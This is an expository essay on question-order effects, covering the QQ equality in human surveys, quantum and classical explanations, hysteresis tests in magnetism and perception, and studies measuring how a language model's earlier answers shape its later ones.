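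Wang and Busemeyer call this regularity the *QQ equality*, short for "quantum question". For any two yes/no questions A and B, it states that the chance of disagreeing answers is the same in both orders:

p(A yes, then B no) + p(A no, then B yes) = p(B yes, then A no) + p(B no, then A yes)

The equality allows large order effects. Changing the order can shift respondents between "yes to both" and "no to both", or between the two ways of answering yes to one question and no to the other, but the total share who give one yes and one no must stay the same. If order has no effect, the equality holds automatically, so only questions with an order effect test it.

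The two shares in the Clinton–Gore poll match more closely than the sample size would suggest. Sampling error alone could easily produce a difference of up to 5.5 percentage points, so this one poll could not rule out a modest violation of the equality. Wang and Busemeyer's own two laboratory experiments are much weaker tests, because they had only about 110 people in each order and differences of 7.6 and 4.3 points counted as consistent with the equality.

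The stronger evidence comes from *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments* (Wang, Solloway and colleagues, 2014), which tested the equality on 72 datasets from 70 national surveys, with 651 to 3,006 participants each, and the two laboratory experiments. According to Inside Science, 66 of the surveys came from the Pew Research Center and four from Gallup, and the equality held whenever the two questions directly followed each other.

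If the equality holds, any change between the two orders in the share of respondents answering "yes to A, no to B" must be matched by an equal and opposite change in the share answering "no to A, yes to B". Busemeyer and Wang (2015), in *Quantum Cognition*, compared these two changes across the 70 surveys and found a correlation of −0.82, with the points close to the predicted line.

The Hall of Fame questions are the clear exception. When Rose came first, 34% of respondents gave different answers about the two players, compared with 19% when Jackson came first. Wang and Busemeyer say their theory predicts this exception. Interviewers explained why each player was ineligible before asking about him, so changing the question order also changed when respondents received this information.

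*Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements* (2015) objects that each explanation could count as part of its question. The experiment would then consist of two longer questions asked in opposite orders, and the equality should hold. This objection matters for conversations, where a question often comes with new information and it is unclear whether that information counts as part of the question.

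### The quantum explanation

Wang and Busemeyer derived the equality from the mathematics of quantum theory, which physicists developed for measurements whose order matters. They used only the mathematics and didn't claim that the brain is a quantum computer.

In the simplest version, a person's belief is an arrow of length one on a flat sheet. Two perpendicular axes represent "yes" and "no" to the Clinton question, and a second pair, rotated by some angle, represents "yes" and "no" to the Gore question. Dropping a perpendicular from the tip of the arrow to an axis gives the arrow's *projection* on that axis. The square of the projection's length is the probability of the answer that axis represents. After the person answers, the arrow lies along the axis for that answer, and its new position determines the probabilities for the next question.

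Wang and Busemeyer give an example in which the two pairs of axes are 45 degrees apart. The arrow starts at a position where the probability of "yes" is 0.70 for Clinton and 0.96 for Gore when each is asked about first. After the respondent answers one question, the arrow is halfway between the two axes of the other, so the probability of "yes" is 0.50 for whichever politician comes second. The gap between the two politicians disappears, which is an extreme form of the assimilation in the Gallup poll.

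The chance that the second answer differs from the first depends only on the angle between the Clinton axes and the Gore axes, and is one half at 45 degrees. The angle is the same whichever question comes first, so this chance is the same in both orders, as the QQ equality requires.

The proof also works with more than two dimensions. Let A stand for projecting the belief onto "yes" to question A, and 1 − A for projecting it onto "no", and likewise for B. Projecting twice onto the same answer changes nothing, so AA = A, but AB and BA can differ. For a given starting belief, the probability of two matching answers when A comes first depends on

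ABA + (1 − A)(1 − B)(1 − A) = 1 − A − B + AB + BA

Exchanging A and B doesn't change the right-hand side, so the probability that the answers match is the same in both orders, as is the probability that they differ. *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* (2026) confirms that every model based on projections satisfies the equality. The prediction has no adjustable parameters, which is unusual in psychology and explains much of the interest in it.

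The flat-sheet version doesn't fit the Gallup poll, because it requires people to change their answer as often after a yes as after a no. When Clinton came first, only 8% of those who trusted Clinton said they didn't trust Gore, while 38% of those who distrusted Clinton said they trusted Gore. *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect* (2015) derives stricter equations for the simplest quantum models and finds that most existing datasets violate them. Models with more dimensions can avoid this problem, but they can also fit a wider range of possible results.

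The effects of leading questions may be harder to explain. *Yes, Prime Minister, question order does matter* (Brody, 2024) analyses an Ipsos poll based on the British sitcom *Yes, Prime Minister*, in which a civil servant shows how to steer a survey. It concludes that simple quantum rules do not readily account for the results, although a quantum explanation still seems possible.

### Explanations without quantum theory

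Ordinary probability theory allows order effects, because the two question orders produce two separate sets of answers. A Bayesian model can condition on the order, and a model with memory can let the second answer depend on the first. Wang and Busemeyer object that such models can fit almost any order effect but generally don't predict the QQ equality.

Some simple classical models do predict it. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, proves this for a model based on repetition, before applying the equality to a language model. With a fixed probability r, a respondent repeats the first answer. Otherwise, they answer the second question as if it had come first. The chance of disagreement is then:

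(1 − r) × [ p(A yes) × p(B no) + p(A no) × p(B yes) ]

The probabilities here are for questions asked first. Swapping A and B doesn't change the result, so the equality holds for any r. Respondents' wish to look consistent could therefore explain the equality without quantum mathematics.

But this particular model fits the surveys badly. With r at about 0.54, it reproduces the 22% disagreement in the Clinton–Gore poll, but it predicts that Clinton gains 12 points when asked about second and Gore loses 12. Excluding people who had no opinion, Clinton actually gained 5 and Gore lost 9. The model also can't produce contrast or a rise in both answers. It predicts larger order effects for pairs of questions whose answers are further apart when each is asked first, but Kang reports that Wang and colleagues tested this on their human data and found a correlation of only 0.04.

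*Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments* responds to Wang and colleagues with a broader class of models in which people repeat choices. Another possible explanation is anchoring, in which people start from their first answer and adjust it too little. Busemeyer and Wang argue that traditional anchoring models fail to explain the results of the 70 surveys. According to Kang, the version Wang and colleagues examined satisfies the equality only if the bias is equally strong in both question orders.

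An even simpler description is that some people treat the two politicians alike, others distinguish between them, and question order doesn't affect who belongs to which group. Suppose 78% of respondents always give the same answer about both men, and the order affects only whether that answer is yes or no. The QQ equality then holds, however large the order effect is. This description assumes the stable 78% instead of explaining it, but it shows that the equality alone can't identify the process behind the answers. The human data do support the equality, at least for pairs of questions asked one right after the other.

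### One order per person

In a split-ballot experiment, each person answers the questions in only one order. Researchers can therefore estimate the average difference between the groups, but they can't tell which respondents would have answered differently in the other order. In the Clinton–Gore poll, the seven-point gain for Clinton is consistent with 7% of people switching to yes, or with 20% switching to yes and 13% to no.

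Opposite shifts can cancel out completely, as they can in averages over a model's answers. Smith describes *conditional* order effects, which occur only after certain answers to the earlier question or change direction depending on that answer. Interviewing everyone again in reverse order would introduce a new problem, because people remember their earlier answers. Crossover designs, which give each subject both treatments, have to account for such carryover effects.

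The comparison between first and second place also tests carryover more directly than path dependence. Only the respondents who get the Clinton question second have already heard about Gore when they answer it. The two groups have received the same questions only after both have given their second answers. To test path dependence, a researcher could then ask everyone a third question, such as whether they approve of the administration, and compare the answers between the two orders.

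A few experiments do return to the first question. *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* (Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues, 2014) points out that people often repeat an earlier answer even after answering another question in between, and that standard quantum theory can't account for both this repetition and an order effect. In the 45-degree example, the theory predicts that someone who says yes about Clinton and then answers about Gore will say yes about Clinton again only half the time.

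In *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, Busemeyer and Wang (2017) tested the quantum prediction that when people answer question A, then B, then A again, the intervening question makes the second answer to A uncertain. They report results in favour of this prediction from 325 people and 12 sets of issues. *Application of Theory of Quantum Instruments to Psychology* (Ozawa and Khrennikov, 2019) instead uses a more general kind of quantum measurement to combine order effects with repeated answers. Kang notes that general quantum measurements don't have to satisfy the QQ equality, so this added flexibility can weaken the original prediction.

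Even the A-B-A sequence does not test hysteresis, because the interviewer does not withdraw question B before asking A again. Respondents may also want to stand by their first answer to A. A standard split-ballot experiment stops earlier, after the second answer, so the 1997 poll does not show whether question order still affected anyone's opinion of Clinton an hour after the interview.

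## How hysteresis is tested in physics and in perception

To test for hysteresis, a researcher has to remove an influence after applying it and see what effect remains, a step that question-order experiments leave out. Physicists have tested magnets this way for more than a century, and psychologists use a similar procedure to study sight and hearing.

### Sweeping a magnet

An experimenter places a piece of iron in a magnetic field, h, and raises the field in steps to a maximum, lowers it through zero to an equally strong field in the opposite direction, and raises it again. At each step they record M, the iron's own magnetisation. At a given h, M is higher when the field is falling than when it is rising, so the measurements form two branches. If M depended only on the present field, they would all lie on one curve.

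Physicists describe the loop between the branches with three quantities. *Remanence* is the magnetisation that remains when the field is back at zero. *Coercivity* is the strength of the opposite field that cancels this magnetisation. The *loop area* adds up the distance between the branches over the whole range of the field:

remanence = M_down(0)

coercivity = h_c, where M_down(−h_c) = 0

loop area = ∫ [ M_down(h) − M_up(h) ] dh

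In a magnet, the area of the hysteresis loop equals the energy that the magnet dissipates in each cycle (Dhar and Sabhapandit, 2025, *Hysteresis in magnets*).

The residual gap in a language model corresponds to remanence. The formula for remanence needs no baseline term, because iron that has never been in a field starts at M = 0.

If the branches cross, parts of the loop cancel out in this formula for the area. *Non-Markovian Collective Motion from Self-Regulated Perceptual Dynamics* (2025) avoids this by ignoring the sign of the distance between the branches. But random error then always adds to the area. If the true probability is 0.50 on both branches and a researcher estimates it from 20 runs on each, the two estimates will differ by about 0.13 on average, even without hysteresis.

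### A loop made of switches

In 1935, the physicist Ferenc Preisach proposed a model that treats a magnet as a collection of independent switches. Each switch turns on when the field rises to one level and turns off only when the field falls to a lower level. Between the two levels, it stays as it was. Many air conditioners work this way, starting at, say, 25 degrees and stopping at 23.

Suppose a magnet has only three switches, and M is the number that are on:

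| Switch | Turns on at | Turns off at |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 3 | −1 |
| Z | 4 | 2 |

The experimenter starts at −1 with everything off, raises the field to 4 and lowers it again:

| Field | On while rising | On while falling |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | none | none |
| 0 | none | Y |
| 1 | none | Y |
| 2 | X | X, Y |
| 3 | X, Y | X, Y, Z |
| 4 | X, Y, Z | X, Y, Z |

The remanence is 1, because Y is still on when the field returns to zero. The coercivity is also 1, because Y turns off at a field of −1. The loop area is the sum of the distances between each switch's two thresholds, 1 + 4 + 2 = 7.

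The result changes if the experimenter never makes the field negative. The first trip from 0 to 4 and back encloses an area of 6, but every later trip encloses only 3. Y stays on after the first trip, so it then raises both branches equally and adds nothing to the area between them. A researcher who discarded the first cycle as a warm-up would therefore miss Y, the switch with the most lasting memory.

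The same three switches also show *return-point memory*. Suppose the field falls from 4 to 1, so that only Y is on, and then rises to 3. X turns on again but Z doesn't, so M is 2, although it was 3 when the field passed the same value on the way down. If the field now returns to 1, X turns off and only Y is on, as before. In general, as long as the field stays between two turning points, returning to either of them restores the state the system had there.

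Larger swings erase the memory of earlier, smaller ones. *Mechanical memories in solids, from disorder to design* (Paulsen and Keim, 2024) describes this in solids that an experimenter deforms back and forth. In the switch model, a deformation of 4% followed by one of 2% generally leaves a different state from either alone, while 2% followed by 4% leaves the same state as 4% alone.

In another experiment, a magnetic needle trained a layer of about 40,000 particles between oil and water by deforming it by 3% 176 times. The experimenters then applied test cycles of increasing size. A 0.5% cycle disturbed the arrangement of the particles, while a 3% cycle almost completely restored it. Real solids follow the switch model only approximately, and a fresh sample needs many cycles before it shows return-point memory.

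Repeating the same round of pressure and withdrawal distinguishes a lasting effect with return-point memory from one that accumulates. In a system with return-point memory, the second round changes nothing further. If the effect accumulates, each round moves the answer a little more, and the Preisach model is the wrong description.

### Lag and lasting memory

A loop can also appear because a system responds late. For example, suppose a gauge shows the field as it was one second ago. When the true value is 5, the gauge reads 4 if the field is rising by one unit per second and 6 if it is falling at the same speed. Plotting the reading against the true field gives two branches 2 units apart. Halving the speed halves the gap to 1 unit, and holding the field still for a second removes it. *Fingerprints of classical memory in quantum hysteresis* (2026) includes a case in which a pure delay produces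 a loop although the response to the delayed signal has no memory.

For this reason, physicists compare sweeps at different speeds. Dhar and Sabhapandit work out the loop area for a single spin, a tiny magnet that points up or down and flips at random, but more often towards the field than away from it. In a strong field that oscillates between −h₀ and +h₀, the area is approximately:

area = 4 h₀ × Γω / (Γ² + ω²)

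Here ω is the frequency of the sweep and Γ is the rate at which the spin adjusts. When the two are equal, the loop's area is 2h₀. At a tenth of that frequency it is 0.40h₀, and at a hundredth it is 0.04h₀. The loop vanishes as the sweep slows down, so it reflects the spin's lag behind the sweep.

The area is also 0.40h₀ at ten times the original frequency, because the spin hardly has time to respond. Slowing a very fast sweep can therefore make a loop larger even when the system has no lasting memory. Comparing two speeds is not enough unless at least one is slow compared with the system's response.

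In a system with two stable states and no random disturbances, the loop area instead approaches a fixed value above zero as the sweep slows down, because the system stays in one state until the field forces it into the other. If the sweep is too narrow for the field to force a switch, the system stays near one state and the experimenter won't see the full loop.

Some systems fall between these two cases because their memory fades extremely slowly. In a standard model of a magnet with random thermal disturbances, the loop shrinks to nothing as the sweep rate falls, but only logarithmically. In three dimensions, Dhar and Sabhapandit's formula implies that lowering the rate from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻¹⁶, in suitable units, would only halve the coercivity. They note that such slow changes are hard to verify in experiments. A claim that memory is lasting therefore has to specify the period over which it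 lasts.

*Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) adds a mood variable to a language model agent and measures the area of the loop formed by the mood's descent and recovery. The area was 4.36 with simple persistence and 21.19 with high inertia, which shows that the variable has a memory. But simple persistence normally produces a lag, and a loop measured at one speed doesn't show whether the mood would recover fully if it had more time.

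### Ascending and descending trials in perception

Psychologists have used sweeps since the nineteenth century to find *thresholds*, such as the faintest tone a person can hear. In the *method of limits*, the experimenter makes the tone louder in steps until the listener reports hearing it, then starts with a loud tone and makes it softer until the listener reports that they can no longer hear it. The two reports usually come at different levels. Researchers traditionally treated the difference as an error and averaged the two levels.

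Part of the difference may be real hysteresis, in which the first percept persists at levels where the person would otherwise perceive something else. But Hock and Schöner (2010), in *Measuring Perceptual Hysteresis with the Modified Method of Limits*, list several other explanations. After pressing the same key ten times, people may press it again out of habit even though their percept has changed. They also need time to decide and respond, and the stimulus may have changed by then. Or they may wait until they are certain. All three delay the report in both directions, which produces the same pattern as hysteresis. People may also report a change only because the trial has gone on for a long time.

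Hock and colleagues developed a modified method that avoids repeated responses. *Bistability and hysteresis in the organization of apparent motion patterns* (Hock, Kelso and Schöner, 1993) used a display based on the corners of an imaginary rectangle. Two spots of light alternate between one pair of diagonally opposite corners and the other. People see the spots move either up and down or from side to side, but never both at once. Which motion they see depends on the rectangle's aspect ratio (height divided by width). Low ratios favour vertical motion and high ratios favour horizontal.

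Ascending trials started at a ratio of 0.5 and descending trials at 2.0, and both moved in steps of 0.25. The experimenters varied where each trial stopped, giving six ascending and six descending types, and mixed them in random order. People answered once per trial, after it ended, and said whether the motion had changed at any time.

To find out when a percept usually changes, the experimenters compared trials that stopped at different ratios. If few people report a change in trials that stop at 1.25 but many do in trials that stop at 1.5, the change usually happens between those values. Participants don't have to respond while the ratio is changing, so habit and slow reactions can't shift the result.

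Hock and Schöner show the results for one participant. In trials that ended on the same display, with a ratio of 1.25, this person still saw horizontal motion every time if the ratio had come down from 2.0, and still saw vertical motion most of the time if it had come up from 0.5.

This design doesn't rule out guesses based on the length of a trial, because trials with more steps also last longer. A later experiment solved this by repeating the first display so that every trial had nine steps. The display could look moving or still, depending on how strongly the brightness of its spots changed, on a scale from 0.1 to 0.9. In trials that ended at 0.5, one participant kept seeing motion in 90% of the descending trials and kept seeing no motion in 58% of the ascending trials. If the direction made no difference, the two figures would add up to 100%.

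Another experiment tested whether people were merely unsure. In some blocks, participants reported whether they had lost their first percept, and in others whether they had seen the alternative. If they went through an uncertain stage between the two percepts, they would lose the first before seeing the second. This gap appeared when people judged which of two paths was longer, because the paths looked equal for a while. With the motion display, the example participant lost one percept and gained the other at the same aspect ratio.

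Hock and colleagues found that slower changes reduced hysteresis in apparent motion because they gave people more opportunities to switch spontaneously. A larger display made each percept more stable and increased hysteresis. A loop that shrinks in a slower sweep can therefore come from a system that only lags, or from one that has two real states and occasionally jumps between them by chance, as a magnet does with thermal disturbances. In both cases, the slower sweep shows that the effect wears off.

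### "Say" and "stay"

Sweeps can also reveal the opposite of hysteresis. Tuller and colleagues (1994), in *The Nonlinear Dynamics of Speech Categorization*, combined a recorded "s" with an artificial "ay" and varied the silent gap between them. Listeners hear "say" when the gap is short and "stay" when it is long. The gap rose from 0 to 76 milliseconds in steps of 4 and then fell again, or fell first and then rose. Each listener heard each sequence five times, and also heard ten random orders.

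In some runs, listeners kept hearing the first word past the point where they switched in the other direction, which is hysteresis. In others they switched early, which the researchers call contrast. According to Tuller's later account, *Categorization and Learning in Speech Perception as Dynamical Processes*, the two patterns were equally common. Listeners switched at the same gap in both directions much less often. They pressed a key after every sound, so habit may explain some of the hysteresis, but it can't explain the contrast.

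Tuller and colleagues described the percept as a ball in a landscape with up to two valleys, one for each word:

rate of change of x = x − x³ − k

Here x is the position of the ball, and k is the tilt of the landscape, which depends on the length of the gap. Both valleys exist only while k is between about −0.385 and +0.385. Within that range, the ball stays in its current valley unless a random disturbance pushes it out. Without disturbances, the ball acts as a Preisach switch with thresholds at those two values. Dhar and Sabhapandit use an equation of the same form for a magnet with two stable states.

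The basic equation doesn't produce contrast, so Tuller and colleagues added the assumption that the tilt changes faster in the second half of a run. This led to a new prediction that the same sound should seem a better example of its word at the end of a sequence than at the beginning. Listeners' ratings in a later experiment confirmed it.

Averaging over listeners can hide both patterns. Carter, Buder and Bidelman (2022), in *Nonlinear dynamics in auditory cortical activity reveal the neural basis*, played seven vowels ranging from "oo" to "ah" to 15 people, in forward, backward and random order. The average boundary between the vowels showed no statistically significant shift, but they classified nine listeners as showing hysteresis and four as showing contrast. Each listener's boundary was similar in the first and second halves of the test, which suggests stable differences between people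 but doesn't by itself prove that the effect of direction was stable.

Contrast can also last for hours. After people hear one clear sound many times, they are less likely to hear it in ambiguous sounds. *Auditory Selective Adaptation Moment by Moment, at Multiple Timescales*, by Samuel and Dumay, cites an older study in which this shift fell from 5.4% to 2.6% after one minute and to 0.5% after 28 minutes. Their own experiments used sounds that cause a much larger shift, and they still found an effect after 5.5 hours when they tested the same ear. In the other ear, they could no longer detect it after 90 minutes. The shift is away from the repeated sound, so its counterpart in a model would be a negative residual gap.

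### What carries over to a conversation

A researcher can apply the idea of a sweep to a language model by comparing its answers at the same level of pressure after an increase and after a decrease. Models have an advantage over real materials because a conversation is easy to copy. *Self-organization, Memory and Learning* (Mungan, Clément and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers can read a memory in a simulated solid by testing separate copies of the trained state. Copies of a real sample may not be available, so experimenters have to test the same sample repeatedly, and each test may change it.

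The numbers are harder to transfer to language models, because pressure has no natural unit. A physicist can measure that one field is twice as strong as another, but a researcher can at best rank messages such as "I'd prefer B" and "I insist on B". Suppose the branches differ by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 at three levels of pressure. If each level counts as one unit, the area is 0.6. If the strongest level counts as two units, the same answers give an area of 0.9. Loop areas from studies with different messages are therefore not comparable. Coercivity has the same problem. Measuring it also requires an opposite pressure, and insisting on A may not be exactly as strong as insisting on B. The residual gap depends less on the scale, because measuring it requires only a point of zero pressure.

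Even that point differs from zero field in a magnet. When an experimenter switches the field off, it no longer acts on the iron, so any remaining effect must be stored in the iron. When a user stops insisting, the earlier insistence stays in the transcript, as it does after the reset instructions that Shnaidman tested. If a researcher deletes the insistent messages and everything that followed from them, the transcript matches the clean one and the gap is zero by construction. A loop in a conversation therefore measures how much earlier pressure influences the model while it is still in the text.

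*Layered Mutability* (2026) illustrates how hard it is to reverse a change cleanly. The experiment changed two sentences of an agent's description of itself, added 50 items of memory under the new description, and then restored the original sentences. On both models tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, the responses remained almost as far from those of an unchanged agent as before the restoration. The 50 remaining items could explain this apparently strong hysteresis, although changing the two sentences alone had already caused most of the difference in wording. *Layered Mutability* also notes that restoring the sentences is itself a change of context that may alter the responses. A general measure of difference between texts can't separate these explanations, because it doesn't show whether an answer has moved back toward those of the unchanged agent.

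Speed also has a different meaning for a model. It does nothing between turns, so waiting an hour before the next message has no effect if the text stays the same. The nearest equivalent of a slower sweep is more turns at each level, but every extra turn adds text, and repeated insistence may add pressure. The falling branch also always comes later in the conversation than the rising one, so drift alone could cause a difference between them. The perception experiments used trials of equal length, which suggests correcting for this by adding neutral turns at the start of the shorter conversations.

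Response repetition in people means that their reports lag behind what they perceive, whereas a model's earlier answers are part of the transcript and can directly influence its next answer. If a model has answered B at five levels of pressure and still answers B when the pressure falls, either the user's old messages or the model's own five answers could be responsible. Asking only once, as in the modified method of limits, removes the second possibility. The researcher can copy the conversation at each level, ask the question in the copy and then discard the copy, so that the main conversation never contains an answer.

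## Question-order experiments on language models

In question-order experiments on language models, researchers leave an earlier answer in the transcript and measure how it changes the next one. They can also write the earlier answer themselves, which lets them test the effect of answers the model would almost never give.

Kang used this design to test the QQ equality, under which the answers to two yes/no questions are equally likely to disagree whichever question comes first. Kang searched the literature up to July 2026 and found no earlier test of it on language models whose answers stay in the conversation.

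### Measuring both orders

For the questions about Clinton and Gore, Kang first asks about Clinton and reads the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Kang then makes two copies of the conversation, writes "yes" as the model's turn in one and "no" in the other, asks about Gore in both, and reads the probabilities again. For example, a model might say yes about Clinton with probability 0.6, and yes about Gore with probability 0.9 after a yes and 0.3 after a no. The chance of a yes followed by a no is then 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, and of a no followed by a yes 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, so the two answers differ with probability 0.18.

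Kang repeats the procedure with Gore first and subtracts:

q = p(answers disagree, Clinton first) − p(answers disagree, Gore first)

The equality predicts q = 0. Kang decided in advance to accept anything between −0.02 and +0.02.

Asking each question in its own conversation and multiplying the probabilities would be simpler, but it would assume that the first answer doesn't influence the second. Putting the whole exchange into a single user message would also change the experiment, because the first answer would no longer appear as the model's own.

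For most of the questions, the model answers A or B, and each user turn begins with a two-line key, such as "A = A few" and "B = Many". Kang runs everything again with the letters swapped, translates the letters back into answers and averages the two runs, so a bias toward the letter A can't shift the average toward either answer.

Kang also checked the read-out probabilities. The model gave at most about 0.00002% of its probability to anything other than the two permitted answers. For a few questions chosen in advance, Kang sampled 200 pairs of answers in each order, and the answer frequencies matched the read-out probabilities. A later check on newer software showed that generating many conversations in one batch could distort the samples, so Kang repeated the sampling one conversation at a time and reached the same conclusions.

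### A repetition rule that passes the test

The figures from the Gallup poll show how Kang's repetition rule, in which the respondent sometimes simply repeats the first answer, satisfies the equality. Suppose the repetition rate is 30%, and the rates of yes in first position are those of the 1997 poll, 50% for Clinton and 68% for Gore. The rates in second position are then:

Gore second: 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.7 × 0.68 = 0.626

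Clinton second: 0.3 × 0.68 + 0.7 × 0.50 = 0.554

Gore loses 5.4 points by coming second and Clinton gains 5.4. The order effect is clear, yet the chance of disagreement is 0.7 × (0.50 × 0.32 + 0.50 × 0.68) = 0.35 in both orders. The four combinations of answers show why:

| Who is honest? | Clinton first | Gore first |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.388 | 0.442 |
| Only Clinton | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| Only Gore | 0.238 | 0.238 |
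| Neither | 0.262 | 0.208 |

Changing the question order shifts 5.4 points between "both" and "neither" and does not change the other two rows. For this reason, a language model that sometimes repeats its last answer would pass the test.

A failure can be more informative. Suppose the respondent repeats a yes 40% of the time but a no only 20% of the time, as someone inclined to agree might. The answers then disagree with probability 0.368 when Clinton comes first and 0.332 when Gore does, so q is 0.036, outside the tolerance. Kang derives a general formula for this case:

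q = (repetition rate after no − repetition rate after yes) × (p(A yes) − p(B yes))

Here A and B are the two questions, and the probabilities are for each question when it is asked first. A researcher could check whether q follows this formula across many pairs of questions if there is reason to think the pairs share the same two repetition rates.

Violations in opposite directions can cancel out across a panel of simulated respondents, so Kang recommends reporting the separate results next to the average.

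### Answers too certain to analyse

Kang tried the procedure on one model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open-weight model that answers without reasoning first. Kang used 18 pairs of questions. Ten came from older surveys, three were questions from such surveys with the names changed (Clinton and Gore became Tony Blair and Gordon Brown, for example) to test whether the model had memorised published results, and five were new. In a second run, Kang told the model to answer as an average American adult would have in the year of the survey, which was possible for eight pairs.

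Almost all the answers were close to certain. Kang calls a pair saturated if one answer has a probability above 0.99 in more than half of the pair's read-outs. By this standard, 17 of the 18 pairs were saturated in the first run and 7 of the 8 in the second. With a threshold of 0.95, all 18 pairs were saturated in the first run, and the count in the second was still 7.

After averaging over the two labellings, 13 of the 18 pairs violated the equality and five satisfied it, but saturation makes both results hard to interpret. When every answer is almost certain, the two answers almost always agree or almost always disagree, so with one labelling q tends to be close to 0, +1 or −1. This leaves no room for a shift of seven points, like Clinton's in the Gallup poll. A pair can also satisfy the equality because the model gives the same two answers in either order, as it did for two questions on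 affirmative action.

The verdicts also depended on which letter stood for which answer. For Clinton and Gore, q was −0.56 with one labelling and +0.92 with the other, an average of +0.18, compared with −0.004 in the human poll. Kang ran 13 question pairs with both labellings, and swapping the letters changed the verdict from violated to satisfied in four of them.

Even when the equality holds, the result can be an average of two very different ones. In one pair about reciprocity, the model answered yes to both questions with an average probability of 0.39 in one order and no to both with near certainty in the other. The two answers always matched, so q was zero despite the large order effect. Kang's figures for the separate labellings imply that the 0.39 combines a probability of about 0.68 with one labelling and 0.09 with the other. It would be a mistake to read the average as the opinion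 of 39% of a simulated population.

Asking the model to play a survey respondent changed its answers without making them more varied. In one pair, q went from −0.01 to −1.00, where −1.00 means that the answers always agreed in one order and always disagreed in the other.

Kang also compared q with the order effects on the two separate answers. If q were larger than the sum of those two effects, the pair would show what physicists call contextuality, a dependence on context that can't be explained by shifts in the separate answers. No pair clearly showed it, though two in the first run were too close to the threshold to tell.

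The pilot doesn't show why the model's answers were nearly certain. Training models to act as assistants may make them more decisive, the forced choice between two letters may contribute, and the model may have a strong preference on some questions. Drawing more samples doesn't solve the problem, because if an answer has probability 0.999, a thousand samples will contain only about one exception. Repeated sampling from one model also doesn't imitate a population of people who disagree with one another. Kang suggests using panels of different personas or models instead.

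### Question order and option order

*Question order* is the order in which the model receives the questions, and *option order* is the order in which the possible answers to one question appear. A model can be sensitive to either, and an experiment that varies only one does not measure sensitivity to the other.

In Kang's key, the line for A always comes before the line for B, so swapping the letters also changes which answer the model reads first. The large label effects may therefore reflect a preference for a letter, for a position in the list, or both. To separate them, a researcher would need four versions of the key, covering both ways of assigning the letters and both line orders, and would need to run each version in both question orders.

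In Armstrong, the model answers Yes or No instead of giving a letter. Its instructions mention Yes first in half of the runs and No first in the rest.

### Two conversations that differ by one word

Armstrong's November 2026 study, which measures the coupling between two successive answers as a shift in log-odds, shows that saturation extends well beyond the model in Kang's pilot. In about two thirds of the question pairs from 19 instruction-tuned models, the model gave its preferred answer to the second question a probability of at least 0.99 when asked that question alone. Only the two smallest models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen3-0.6B, had no such pairs.

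The questions concern 120 activities, foods, animals and social groups. Armstrong wrote six questions for each category, such as whether an animal is dangerous, cute or a good pet. Six questions make 30 ordered pairs, so the 120 subjects give 3,600 pairs. In the main version, the system prompt tells the model that it is a randomly selected adult taking a short opinion survey.

Changing the first answer from No to Yes moved the probability of Yes on the second question by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the 22 models, and by 71 points in the other, Qwen3-0.6B. In 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, a first Yes made a second Yes less likely for most question pairs.

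Some of this influence is reasonable, since someone who has just called a tomato a fruit has a reason not to call it a vegetable. Armstrong measures whether the first answer has an influence but doesn't judge whether it should.

The negative couplings rule out the repetition rule as a general description of these models. Under that rule, every coupling is positive, and the probability of Yes is higher after a Yes than after a No by exactly the repetition rate. Only Qwen3-0.6B has a positive coupling in every pair, as the rule requires.

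The coupling measures the influence of the earlier answer, which is only part of a question-order effect. Both of Armstrong's conversations contain the first question, so any effect of merely being asked it cancels out, whereas a split-ballot experiment would detect it. For example, if a question about American reporters reminds people of fairness whatever they answer, the next answer changes in a split-ballot survey, but the coupling could still be zero.

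### A shared direction inside the models

Armstrong also looked for the source of the coupling inside the models. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. Armstrong subtracts the list for "No" from the list for "Yes" at the first answer and calls the resulting direction the question's commitment direction.

The more similar the directions of two questions are, the more strongly the first answer tends to pull the second towards it. The rank correlation between similarity and coupling ranged from 0.43 to 0.85 across the 22 models. Armstrong calculated the correlation on subjects that were not used to choose which layer to examine. A correlation remains after controlling for the text of the questions, so similar wording alone doesn't explain it.

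The directions also share a large component across topics. Armstrong tested whether this shared direction causes the coupling by replacing the activations' component along it with its average value in ordinary text, at each layer where later tokens pick up the first answer. At most 17% of the coupling remained in any model, even when Armstrong sorted the pairs by how certain the model had been. Removing a random direction from the instruction-tuned models left most or all of the coupling. This is stronger evidence than the correlation because the intervention changes the answers.

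The direction's effect on the answer to a later question varies much more. Armstrong pushed the models' internal numbers a fixed distance towards "Yes" and recorded which way the second answer moved. Before instruction tuning, no answers moved towards "No" in Mistral-7B or Qwen3-4B. After it, 49% did in Mistral-7B and 14% in Qwen3-4B. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share rose from 21% to 43% with instruction tuning. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the model that Kang tested, it was 96%.

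The components that carry the first answer forward also differ between models. A transformer, the standard design for language models, moves information from earlier tokens to later ones through many small units called attention heads. The ten most influential heads accounted for all of the coupling in the three smallest instruction-tuned models, but the top ten accounted for 28% to 40% in models with 70 to 72 billion parameters. A detailed explanation of the effect in a small model may not apply to a large one.

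Changing only the system prompt reversed the effect in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. The share of pairs with a positive coupling was 12% when the prompt described a survey respondent and 81% when it described a helpful assistant. The ten attention heads that produced the coupling under the survey prompt shifted the answer in the opposite direction under the assistant prompt. Armstrong made this comparison in six models, and in the other five the same heads had similar effects under both prompts.

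This may help explain why Kang's results for the same model changed so much when the instructions asked it to answer as an average American, although the prompts and questions were different. It also means that an order effect measured while a model simulates a respondent may not apply when the same model works as an assistant.

### What removal costs

Removing the shared direction at every token seriously damaged some models. Armstrong measured the damage partly by perplexity, which rises when a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity rose by no more than 9% in 14 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, but it rose more than fifteenfold in Gemma-2-27B, which also lost 23 percentage points on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

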